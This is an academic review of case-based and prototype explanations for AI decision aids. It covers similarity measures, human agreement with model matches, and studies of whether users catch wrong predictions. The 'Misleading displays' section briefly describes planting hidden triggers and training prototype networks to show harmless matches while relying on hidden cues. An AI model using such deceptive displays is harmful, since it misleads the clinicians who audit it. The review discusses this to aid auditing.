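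Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training is at fault. He argues that if the model has to keep every list at length 1 while it learns, nobody can rescale the lists afterwards without breaking that rule. Many current text and image models are trained this way. He agrees that scaling the lists to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions.

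G and H reveal a gap in his proof. At length 1, they are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first number by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their similarity has risen from 0 to 0.5. The proof does not cover cases where stretching one dimension offsets shrinking another. A third patient at (1, 0) would rule this out, because the length of her list would grow to 1.22. In a large and varied case base, such an offset is very unlikely to work for every patient, so Bouhsine's remedy should usually make the similarity unique, though not necessarily relevant to the decision.

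As another remedy, Steck and colleagues suggest comparing cases by the model's predictions instead of its embeddings. The aid would then call two patients similar if it predicted similar responses to the same treatments. Rescaling can't change this similarity score, and a doctor could understand what it meant. For text, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model.

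### Equally accurate models with different weights

Named features have a related problem when they are correlated. Suppose that in a hospital's records, oxygen shortfall and breathing rate always rise and fall together. An aid that puts a weight of 0.8 on oxygen shortfall and none on breathing rate will then calculate the same distances between past patients as one with those weights swapped. The two aids differ only when the pattern breaks, for example with a sedated patient whose oxygen is low but whose breathing is slow. Accuracy on the old records can't show which aid to trust for that patient.

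Researchers call it the Rashomon effect when many different models are about equally accurate. In *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 100 small neural networks. They kept the networks with about average accuracy and grouped them by how much each feature mattered. The networks formed two or three distinct groups on each of the three datasets, which covered diabetes, adrenal tumours and wheat seeds.

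The grouping also depended on how Kaden and colleagues measured importance. Agreement between the groups from their two measures was only 0.07 to 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These networks were not similarity models, so the study doesn't show how often learned similarity weights vary in this way. But the datasets had only 7 to 11 features, and a model with more features would probably leave more room for disagreement. Kaden and colleagues suggest having specialists discuss the different profiles, which seems sensible. Some prototype systems go further and let people choose among equally accurate models.

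### Misleading displays

Hubert Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek showed in 2025 that people can deliberately manipulate prototype networks, which many researchers regard as interpretable by design. They describe attacks that change the prototypes or plant a hidden trigger in the model. They warn that seeing a matching picture can give users a false sense of security.

A network like ProtoPNet adds up an image's similarities to its prototypes, and anyone can check the sum. The weak point is the embedding, because whoever trains the network decides which images end up close together in it. A dishonest developer could try to train the network so that a harmless-looking prototype scored highly whenever the network was responding to something else, such as a hospital's logo on a scan. The displayed numbers would still add up to the output, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the deception.

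### What users and auditors could notice

Someone who relies on the aid can notice problems visible in the cases themselves. She might see that a displayed patient's outcome contradicts the advice, or that the hospital admitted him for a reason that doesn't apply to her patient. If the aid searches written notes, she might see that "no history of stroke" has brought up a patient with a history of stroke. If it highlights pairs of features, she could object to a link like the one between "doll" and "dollar". Over several weeks, she might notice that the same record keeps appearing for very different patients, as happened with the influence function.

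A user has almost no chance of noticing that the aid found the cases after making its prediction, that another case had more influence, or that an equally accurate model would have shown her different patients. The cases on her screen can look sensible in all three situations. Choosing a display method because its cases look plausible makes these problems even harder to notice. A method that nearly always shows cases with the same outcome as the prediction will rarely show her one that contradicts it, even when the training data contain an influential case that does.

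A technical auditor can check for these problems by deleting displayed cases, repeating the randomisation test, retraining the model from different starting values and asking which penalty the developer used. Most of these checks require access to the model and its training data. An auditor who can only submit queries could still test claims about what would change the prediction, and hide parts of a query to see how the output changes.

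Some of the auditor's results could also help the user. Suppose the developer trains the model 20 times and finds that Patient B is among the five nearest cases in 19 versions, while Patient C is among them in only six. If the aid showed these counts next to each patient's case, a doctor would know that C's place on the list depended largely on chance, without needing to understand the embedding.

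## Do people and models agree on which cases are similar?

A doctor who checks a decision aid by looking at the cases it retrieved relies on her own sense of which patients are similar. If the aid measures similarity differently, she may misjudge whether a match is sound. Most of the evidence about how human and model judgments of similarity differ comes from image classifiers, because almost anyone can say whether two pictures look alike.

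### Rating a network's matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies, each with 50 participants, that tested whether people can use the explanations that come with image classifiers. Two of the classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of a picture with prototypes. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, while ProtoTree follows a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether the picture contains a particular prototype, until it reaches a class.

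Participants saw photographs of birds without the species names, so that they couldn't rely on knowledge of birds. They rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph that the network had matched with it. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. ProtoPNet's scores have no common scale across images, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings instead. The correlations were −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in another (p = 0.12), neither significantly different from zero. These p-values correspond to about ten data points, too few for even a correlation of 0.6 to be significant, so the ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence of how much people and the model disagree.

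Another of the studies came closer to an audit by asking participants to go through ProtoTree's steps and pick the first one they disagreed with, if any. Their answers separated right predictions from wrong ones 52.8 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. They did understand decision trees, scoring 86.5 per cent on questions about a simple one. Participants also accepted most of the models' wrong predictions, 53.6 per cent of ProtoPNet's and 62.8 per cent of ProtoTree's.

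Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise this design in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, arguing that people use rating scales differently and that the rectangles marking each prototype often covered more than the network had responded to. They drew tighter outlines and asked simpler questions about six prototype networks, using pictures of birds, cars and animals such as wolves and foxes.

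Davoodi and colleagues had participants compare 1,156 pairs, each made up of a prototype and the matching part of a new picture, and choose the pair that was more alike. This ranks the networks but can't show whether any of them is good, so another test with 1,984 pairs let participants answer "both" or "none". The researchers also asked whether each prototype made sense by itself, and whether people could work out which class the network had chosen.

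| Network | Prototype makes sense by itself | Match looks similar | People identify the network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |

People found even the best network's matches similar less than half the time. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because a participant who found both pairs similar could have picked only the better one. As the other columns show, people could usually see what a TesNet prototype depicted and tell which class the network had chosen, but they rejected most of the comparisons that led to that choice.

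The values in the last column are high partly because each match came with a class number and a confidence figure, so participants could find the answer by looking for the class number that appeared most often with high confidence. Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the ten strongest prototypes could reproduce the network's decision. A doctor could likewise follow an aid's calculation while disagreeing with every similarity score in it.

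### What a matching picture can hide

People and a network may also both judge two pictures to be similar, but for different reasons. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They show that the network can give a high similarity score to patches that look different to a person, and a low score to patches that look alike.

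Researchers altered photographs with noise too faint for people to see, so that the network would match things that look different. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head before the noise was added and its stomach afterwards, with an even higher score. The network still named the right species. In a test on 200 photographs, the noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5 per cent of them for one version of the network and 93 per cent for another. Training the network to resist such noise cut these rates to 34 and 27 per cent but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

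Someone has to tamper with the picture to add such noise, but the opposite failure could easily happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the bird species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. People can barely see the compression, but when the network received an uncompressed photograph of one of these species, the photograph's similarity to the prototype was much lower than the compressed copy's. The network was 80 to 82 per cent accurate on test photographs compressed in the same pattern as the training set, but only 45 to 50 per cent accurate on the originals.

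The network had evidently learned to use image compression as a clue to the species, although its explanations showed parts of birds. If most of an aid's pneumonia X-rays came from one hospital that compressed its files, the aid could match a new patient with past ones partly by file format, and the doctor would see two pairs of lungs that looked reasonably alike. Compressing a random half of the training pictures made the bird scores much steadier but didn't fully solve the problem, and a developer has to suspect compression before trying this.

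Ordinary changes to a picture, such as rotation, can also change which prototypes a model matches it to. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, and one of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes was then a patch of background from another species. ProtoTree's decision path didn't change. They also asked 15 people about prototypes for everyday objects. The 15 unanimously judged only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's to be useful.

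Part of the difficulty is that a single example doesn't show which of its features make it similar. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address this in *This Looks Like Those* with ProtoConcepts, which represents each prototype as a ball in the embedding space instead of a single point. The ball contains several training patches that all count as equally similar to the prototype, so the display can show several and the user can look for what they have in common. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displayed one patch with a red throat, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the red throat mattered. The patches from ProtoConcepts instead suggested a grey head and the transition to a pale breast, with a throat that could be red or grey.

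Ma and colleagues tested whether two groups of about 50 people could tell what a network had predicted from its explanations. For each of ten photographs, participants saw the explanations for the network's two most likely classes and had to say which one it had chosen. Those shown ProtoConcepts explanations were right 62.1 per cent of the time, which is still low for a choice between two options. Those shown ordinary ProtoPNet explanations were right 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Participants did not rate similarity, so the study shows that several examples make a network's choice easier to guess, but not whether people agree with its comparisons.

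*This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of prototype models that covers 53 papers, lists the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved. One recent model separates the effect of colour on a match from that of shape and texture, but doesn't separate shape from texture. A vision-language model could describe each match in words, but the description might not reflect how the classifier reached its decision. The review's more promising suggestion is to change one property of the picture, such as its colour, and check whether the prototype still matches. An auditor could do this without understanding the embedding. The review also notes that researchers rarely test explanations with experts on real tasks because it costs too much.

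### Training on human judgements

Instead of explaining a network's similarities to people, a developer can train the network to measure similarity more as people do. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, did this with triplets. A person looks at a reference picture and two candidates, and chooses the candidate that looks more like the reference. The network then learns from these choices and from the correct labels together, by minimising

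$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)} -\log p(y \mid x) \; + \; (1-\lambda) \sum_{(r,\,a,\,b)} \max\big(d(r,a) - d(r,b) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

The first sum penalises the network for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability. The penalty is 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, and 0.69 if it is 0.5. In the second sum, $r$ is the reference, $a$ is the candidate the person chose, $b$ is the other candidate, and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. This penalty is zero when the chosen candidate is closer to the reference than the other by at least 1. If the chosen candidate is at a distance of 2 and the other at 1.5, the penalty is 1.5, and if training changes those distances to 1 and 2.5, it falls to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums, and Liu and colleagues used 0.5.

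Liu and colleagues tried the method on 200 pictures of butterflies and moths and on 3,166 chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumonia. Online workers supplied 4,000 triplets for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays, and each set of triplets cost at most about $80. For the insects, the researchers dropped the 16 per cent of triplets in which the worker chose a candidate of the wrong class over one of the right class.

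They then used the embedding to choose examples for people in two ways:

- Neutral: show the nearest example from each class, such as the nearest butterfly and the nearest moth.
- Persuasive: show the nearest example from the class the network predicts and the farthest example from the other class.

Liu and colleagues don't recommend the persuasive method for real use. They included it because it should work well only if the network's distances match what people see. With either method, participants saw the new picture and the two examples, but not the network's prediction, and then chose a class. Some participants saw neighbours from the human-aligned network, others saw neighbours from an ordinary network trained only on labels, and a third group saw a random example from each class.

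| Examples shown | Correct on butterflies and moths | Correct on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, human-aligned network | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Neutral, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Persuasive, human-aligned network | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Persuasive, ordinary network | 79.5% | 77.0% |

The ordinary network classified about 97 per cent of the pictures correctly by itself in both tasks. But its nearest neighbours helped people no more than random examples did on the X-rays, and clearly less on the insects. So a network's high accuracy doesn't show that it will retrieve helpful cases.

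A simulation by Liu and colleagues suggests that human judgement mattered most. When they replaced a simulated person's judgements with triplets based only on the labels, that person's accuracy with neutral examples fell from 94.9 to 72.3 per cent. When they kept only triplets whose two candidates belonged to the same class, which contained no information about the labels, accuracy was 96 per cent.

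### Why were the gains so large?

If the aligned network retrieves cases that look more similar, people should choose them in a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues showed participants a picture with two neighbours, one from each network, and asked which was closer to it. Participants chose the aligned neighbour 53.2 per cent of the time for the insects, which was barely statistically significant, and 51.6 per cent of the time for the X-rays, which showed no detectable preference. It seems odd that such a slight difference in similarity could raise accuracy by 35 percentage points on the insects and 15 on the X-rays.

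This comparison covered only neighbours from the same class, and two photographs of the same kind of butterfly may look about equally close to a third. Participants in the main experiment also saw a neighbour from the other class, but nobody asked people to compare neighbours from that class directly. Liu and colleagues instead used a simulated judge, a network trained only on the human triplets. It selected the aligned neighbour in 70 per cent of same-class comparisons and 97.5 per cent of other-class comparisons.

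This does not supply the missing explanation, because its effect would be in the opposite direction. Suppose the new picture shows a butterfly. To a person, the ordinary network's butterfly is at a distance of 2.1 from it and its moth at 5, while the aligned network's butterfly is at 2 and its moth at 3. Someone who picks the class of the more similar picture is right both times, but the choice is harder with the aligned network because its moth looks more like the new picture. The simulated judge, which follows exactly this rule, was right 87.5 per cent of the time with either network's neighbours. Real people scored 95.3 per cent with one network's neighbours and 60.5 per cent with the other's.

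So either the simulated judge mispredicted how the other-class neighbours look to people, or people did something other than pick the closer picture. The judge had learned from the same pool of human triplets as the aligned network, so it may have favoured that network's choices. Alternatively, when a moth has the same pose and kind of background as the butterfly, the remaining differences, such as the antennae, may be easier to notice. Showing people the other-class neighbours and asking which looks closer would help to decide between these explanations. Without that test, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of cases strongly affects people's decisions, but it doesn't do much to show that the aligned cases looked much more similar to them.

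It is also unclear how much the aligned network learned about the X-rays. In one of the paper's tables, the network predicts new human judgements with at most 60 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for the ordinary network, but the text gives a best figure of 72 per cent.

### Justification or persuasion

A case that looks convincing may have had nothing to do with the prediction. A developer could train one network to classify X-rays and another only to find X-rays that look alike, then display the second network's choices as support for the first network's answers. Those choices would look convincing whatever the first network had relied on. Liu and colleagues raise this objection and call such a display persuasion rather than justification. They therefore use a single embedding for both tasks, so that a displayed neighbour is close to the new picture in the representation the classifier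 uses.

This rules out the most obvious form of deception, but a shared embedding doesn't guarantee that the visible resemblance affected the prediction. Suppose an X-ray's embedding has two numbers. The first describes the general look of the lungs on a scale from 0 to 10, and the second is 1 if the file was compressed and 0 if it wasn't. The classifier's final layer uses only the second number, because nearly all the pneumonia X-rays in the training set were compressed. A new X-ray at (4, 1) is classified as pneumonia, and its nearest pneumonia case is at (4.2, 1). The two look alike, but the network would have predicted pneumonia however the lungs looked. The combined formula doesn't prevent this, since both parts of the penalty can be low. Deleting the displayed X-ray from the case base wouldn't change the prediction either.

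In one simulation, Liu and colleagues used pictures of two fictional insect species that differ in head and body size, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. The simulated person judged similarity only by tail length and texture, and so had no basis for telling the species apart. With persuasive examples from the aligned network, this person still chose the correct species every time, because the network had learned which features the person used and selected an insect of the predicted species with a similar tail and texture. The person's answers were correct because the network's predictions were, and a wrong prediction would have led the person to the wrong answer just as easily. Liu and colleagues warn that choosing examples this way could increase overreliance.

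Neutral examples are safer because they include the best case for each answer. In the same simulation, this person chose the right species only 75.9 per cent of the time with neutral examples, which better reflects that they were looking at the wrong features. A doctor who sees the most similar admitted patient and the most similar discharged patient can at least compare them, whereas a doctor who sees only cases that agree with the aid's advice has to find a counterexample herself.

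None of this tests whether people can audit an aid, because the participants saw no predictions and had no weights to inspect. They were also laypeople who got only a short introduction to chest X-rays, so they may have judged similarity by whatever was most conspicuous. Liu and colleagues expect the aligned network to help experts too, but doctors might notice different features, and their triplets might produce a different embedding. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the network can pick up biases from the workers or from the patients in the pictures.

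### Similarity that changes with the context

A network trained on triplets still gives each pair of cases one fixed distance, whereas Tversky and Nosofsky both argued that people weigh features differently depending on the context or task. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let the similarity change with a context picture. For two pictures with embeddings $x_i$ and $x_j$, and a context picture $c$, the similarity is

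$$s_{ij \mid c} = x_i^\top A_c \, x_j$$

A small neural network computes the table of weights $A_c$ from the context picture. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to pick the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Suppose the embedding had only two numbers, one for animals and one for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.7, 0.7). With equal weights, the cart has a similarity of 0.7 to both of the others, so the dog and the canoe are equally good answers. If the context picture shows a deer, the network might raise the weight on animals to 2 and lower the weight on vehicles to 0.5. The cart's similarity is then 1.4 to the dog and 0.35 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out, which is also the answer that people's choices implied.

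Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million such triplets of everyday pictures. When they started from a network that several of them had already helped to align with human judgements, a fixed adjustment predicted the odd one out 59.8 per cent of the time and the context-sensitive version 68.7 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But the original participants had a different task, which was to choose the two pictures out of eight that were most similar to a central one. Born and colleagues assumed that these two were also more similar to each other than to a picture the person hadn't chosen, which need not be true.

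For a decision aid, the relevant context would be the decision being made, so the weights could differ between admissions and home visits, for example. This would fit a doctor's judgement better than one fixed set. But if a network produced new weights for every query, they would be harder to audit, because the doctor could not check one set and rely on it for the next patient. A separate fixed set for each kind of decision would keep some of the benefit and leave her with only a few sets to learn.

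### When should a model disagree with people?

Closer agreement with people isn't always an improvement. Liu and colleagues varied how well their simulated person's sense of similarity suited the task, and measured it by how often the insect that looked most similar to that person belonged to the right species. The table gives the person's accuracy with neutral examples from three networks:

| How often the most similar-looking insect is the right species | Ordinary network | Aligned, all human judgements | Aligned, without judgements that contradict the labels |
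|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

When the person's sense of similarity was imperfect, copying all of it gave worse results than ignoring it. Dropping the judgements that contradicted the labels removed the harm, but this works only if the labels are more reliable than the person's judgement. If the labels are doctors' own diagnoses, they probably won't reflect signs that doctors overlook. Labels based on what later happened to the patients would be more useful. Filtering by label also can't correct a judgement about two candidates from the same class, because neither choice contradicts a label.

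Suppose a faint pattern in some X-rays predicts that a patient will get worse within days, but doctors don't notice it. An aid that fully shared their sense of similarity would match a patient who has the pattern with patients who don't, and would miss the danger. In this case, the aid should judge similarity differently from the doctors. *This looks like what?* notes that feedback can lower a model's accuracy when the features it has learned don't match human intuition. If a hospital let doctors vote down every match that looked strange, they might remove matches based on the pattern along with the mistaken ones.

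A match based on a real sign of illness that doctors haven't noticed looks just as strange to a doctor as one based on file format. She can't tell them apart by looking at the cases, but a developer often can by running tests. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from their bird photographs, accuracy collapsed, which showed that compression was a false clue. A real sign of illness should still predict outcomes after the developer converts every X-ray to the same format, and in patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. If it does, the aid should keep using it and mark it on the X-rays so that doctors can learn to see it. A doctor's complaint that two patients look nothing alike is therefore a good reason to run these tests, but not enough to justify changing the weights.

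## Does seeing the cases and weights help people catch wrong decisions?

Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people who use AI systems, but few of them measured whether people catch the system's mistakes. A study of the hospital aid's explanations could ask any of four questions:

- Do doctors like them? The doctors rate how convincing or trustworthy the explanations are.
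- Can doctors predict the aid? They guess what it will advise for a new patient.
- Do doctors decide better? The researchers count correct decisions with and without the aid.
- Do doctors detect the aid's errors? The researchers count how often doctors reject wrong advice, and how often they also reject right advice.

Measuring whether people catch wrong decisions is the only direct test of whether they can audit the weights. Even this test is incomplete, because a doctor can reject bad advice without knowing which weight caused it.

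Better decisions are easy to mistake for error detection. A doctor's accuracy with an aid is

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,k + (1-a)\,c$$

where $a$ is the share of the aid's recommendations that are right, $k$ is the share of right recommendations she follows, and $c$ is the share of wrong ones that she replaces with the right decision. Suppose the aid is right about 80 of 100 patients. By herself, the doctor would be right about 60, including 8 of the 20 that the aid gets wrong. If she follows the aid every time, her accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but she now catches none of its errors. A colleague who follows 90 per cent of the right advice and corrects half of the wrong advice scores 82 per cent. Their accuracy is almost the same, although only the colleague is checking the aid.

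### Rating the display

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, studied how people rate different ways of showing a past case. Their case-based system predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The 89 participants each went through 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, and nobody told them which. Each prediction came with one of four displays:

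- the nearest past case by itself
- the nearest case with a table of its similarities and differences
- the nearest case with the same information as text
- the nearest case next to a counterexample, the most similar case with the opposite outcome.

Participants rated whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. The table scored higher than the counterexample on all three ratings, and the nearest case alone scored higher than the counterexample on convincingness and trust. The table did not score significantly higher than the nearest case alone, so the study gives little reason to add a table.

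All three ratings depended on whether the prediction was right. Gates and colleagues think wrong predictions lowered the ratings but write that they "cannot definitively state this". Even a clear drop would be only indirect evidence that participants caught errors, because the study didn't ask them whether each prediction was right.

The counterexample's low scores are a problem for auditing because it was the only display guaranteed to include a case with the opposite outcome. Such a case should make a prediction less convincing, which is useful when half the predictions are wrong. A developer who chose the display with the best ratings would drop the one that might help most with catching errors. Gates and colleagues mention an earlier study by Dónal Doyle and colleagues, in which counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect.

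Some recent evidence supports showing people both sides, although it comes from written arguments instead of cases. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, half of which were wrong. Based on the published figures, participants accepted about 54 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 57 per cent when they also saw an argument for it, and 47 per cent when they saw arguments for and against it. With 25 people per group and eight questions each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

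Similar cases can also make a mistake look more reasonable. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, tested a twin system in which a neural network read handwritten digits and its nearest-neighbour twin supplied similar digits. Participants judged whether the network's answers were correct. According to the summary in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), seeing the nearest neighbours did not change how people judged correct answers, but it made them see the errors as "less incorrect". *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people. It also found that people trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above 4 per cent.

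Suppose a network classifies a badly written 4 as a 9 and displays three similar-looking 9s. The user may still see a 4, but the mistake now seems understandable. She may be right about that, and it doesn't mean she accepts the answer. People can usually see for themselves which digit is correct, but a doctor can't see whether a patient will get worse next week, so convincing neighbours could do more harm in medicine.

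### Visible weights and a flat with three bathrooms

In the largest test of visible weights, 3,800 people across four experiments estimated the selling prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*). The model multiplied each feature of a flat by a weight and added up the results. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, but only some participants could see the weights. In the first two experiments, the model used either two features or eight.

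The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. These weights are easier to understand than similarity weights because each has a direction and a value in dollars. If people can't use them to find a mistake, they will probably also struggle to find one using a similarity weight, such as 0.33 on oxygen.

The researchers invented a flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms so that the model would make a large mistake. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. Participants who saw the weights could work out why the price was so high, but they corrected the prediction less than participants who didn't see them.

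| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no with it |

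People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where following it would have helped, and they were worse at correcting its large mistake. Measuring only prediction or confidence would have made the visible weights look helpful.

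Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, and so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Its warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual would have helped people no matter why they had missed it. That experiment's model also had weights for only two features, so showing them added little information. Perhaps seeing a price built up step by step made it look justified, or drew attention away from the flat itself.

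The model made its mistake because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, not because any single weight was wrong. The bathroom weight worked well for ordinary flats, so someone who checked each weight separately might have approved them all. The researchers asked people only for prices, so the experiments don't show what people would have found if asked to inspect the weights.

### Similar cases or feature weights

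Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of explanation directly in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 people without help, then judged the same 16 with an AI prediction and an explanation. The researchers chose the 16 so that the AI was wrong about six.

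Half of the people saw an explanation showing how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. The rest saw one showing the two most similar past cases, with the true answer and the AI's prediction for each. Both explanations were post-hoc. The AI was a random forest, the weights came from a linear model fitted around each query, and a separate search found the cases.

The table gives the share of correct decisions. The figures for wrong predictions come from adding up the counts that Chen and colleagues published.

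| | Income, all | Income, AI wrong | Profession, all | Profession, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61% | 41% | 60% | 47% |
| AI prediction with feature weights | 61% | 18% | 64% | 23% |
| AI prediction with two similar cases | 71% | 38% | 71% | 49% |

When shown similar cases, people were more accurate than they were alone and more accurate than the AI, which was right 62.5 per cent of the time. But they avoided about as many of the AI's errors as they did without it, so the improvement came from following the AI when it was right. When shown feature weights, they avoided only about half as many errors as they did alone.

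The published counts also suggest that people often caught wrong predictions by noticing that the AI had been wrong about the similar past cases too. People saw 78 wrong predictions, each shown with two past cases. For 23 of these, the display showed that the AI had been wrong about both past cases, and people decided 20 of the 23 correctly. They decided only 14 of the other 55 correctly. In this study, whenever the AI had been wrong about both past cases, its new prediction was also wrong.

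People therefore seem to have relied mainly on the AI's record with similar cases. Judging by what they said while deciding, some also compared the cases closely and learned from them, but this worked less often when the AI's record looked good. A developer could provide the record without asking users to judge similarity. Rosaler and colleagues calculated the average error on similar past bond trades, which provides much the same information automatically.

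Feature weights did help some participants, mostly those with machine learning experience, notice one kind of problem. They distrusted a prediction when the explanation gave a large weight to gender. They thought gender should not count at all, so they could object without knowing the correct weight. A weight of 0.33 on oxygen would not stand out in this way, even if it should be 0.8.

The study was small, and Chen and colleagues describe its statistics as exploratory. Almost three quarters of the participants often used machine learning or AI tools, or considered themselves experts, so they were probably better prepared than most users to doubt an AI.

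### A flaw the user doesn't know about

An audit should also reveal faults that affect the whole model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building image classifiers with a known flaw. They added a false clue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. To check that a classifier had learned to use the clue, they added it to images the classifier had placed in other classes. They counted the classifier as flawed if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the clue's class.

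The researchers then asked 200 people to assess models that recognised dog breeds. They warned one group about possible false clues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations: highlighted pixels, a ranking of concepts such as stripes, or the training images with the most influence on the prediction. They rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings:

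| Display | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ranked concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw ranked concepts clearly rejected the flawed model, and only with a warning. Of the three explanations, the influential training images are the closest to a display of past cases. People who saw them gave sound and flawed models the same median rating, with or without a warning. Compared with the predictions alone, the images made unwarned participants more cautious, but equally so about both models.

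Adebayo and colleagues also ran tests without users that help explain this. When an image contained the false clue, more of its top-ranked training images contained the clue too, so someone who suspected the clue could confirm it. When the image didn't contain the clue, a statistical test could not distinguish the flawed model's rankings from the sound model's. An auditor therefore has to suspect the right clue and then choose an image that contains it, which a doctor usually can't do because she doesn't choose her patients.

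They also warn that a flawed model can do well on a version of Hanawa and colleagues' same-class test. Every training image with the tag belongs to one class, so a model that matches tags will retrieve images from only that class, and this flaw makes its explanation look better.

### Studies with doctors

Clinical reader studies ask medical staff to interpret the same kind of scan or recording with and without an aid. In the largest one here, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for each photograph of a skin lesion, first alone and then with one of several kinds of help from the same neural network.

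Readers' accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent when the network displayed a probability for each diagnosis, but didn't improve when it displayed similar photographs with known diagnoses. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds on each case when shown similar photographs, compared with 4.6 seconds when shown probabilities, and they opened fewer of the similar photographs as the study went on. Tschandl and colleagues note that another form of image retrieval might work better.

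They also tested wrong advice by altering the AI's probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis came out on top. Among 155 readers, a median gain in accuracy of 9.5 percentage points turned into a loss of 6.3, and readers at every level of experience did worse. This is good evidence that doctors follow wrong advice. But the researchers didn't repeat the test with similar photographs, so we don't know whether seeing them would have helped readers avoid following it.

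Retrieval has looked more useful for lung scans. Jooae Choe and colleagues reported in 2022 that eight readers diagnosed 46 per cent of 80 CT scans correctly unaided and 61 per cent after seeing the three most similar scans with their diagnoses. Alina Barnett and colleagues reported a similar result in 2024 with a prototype network for EEGs, which record electrical activity in the brain. Eight medical professionals' accuracy on 100 samples rose from 47 to 71 per cent with the network's help. These averages don't show how many wrong suggestions the readers rejected.

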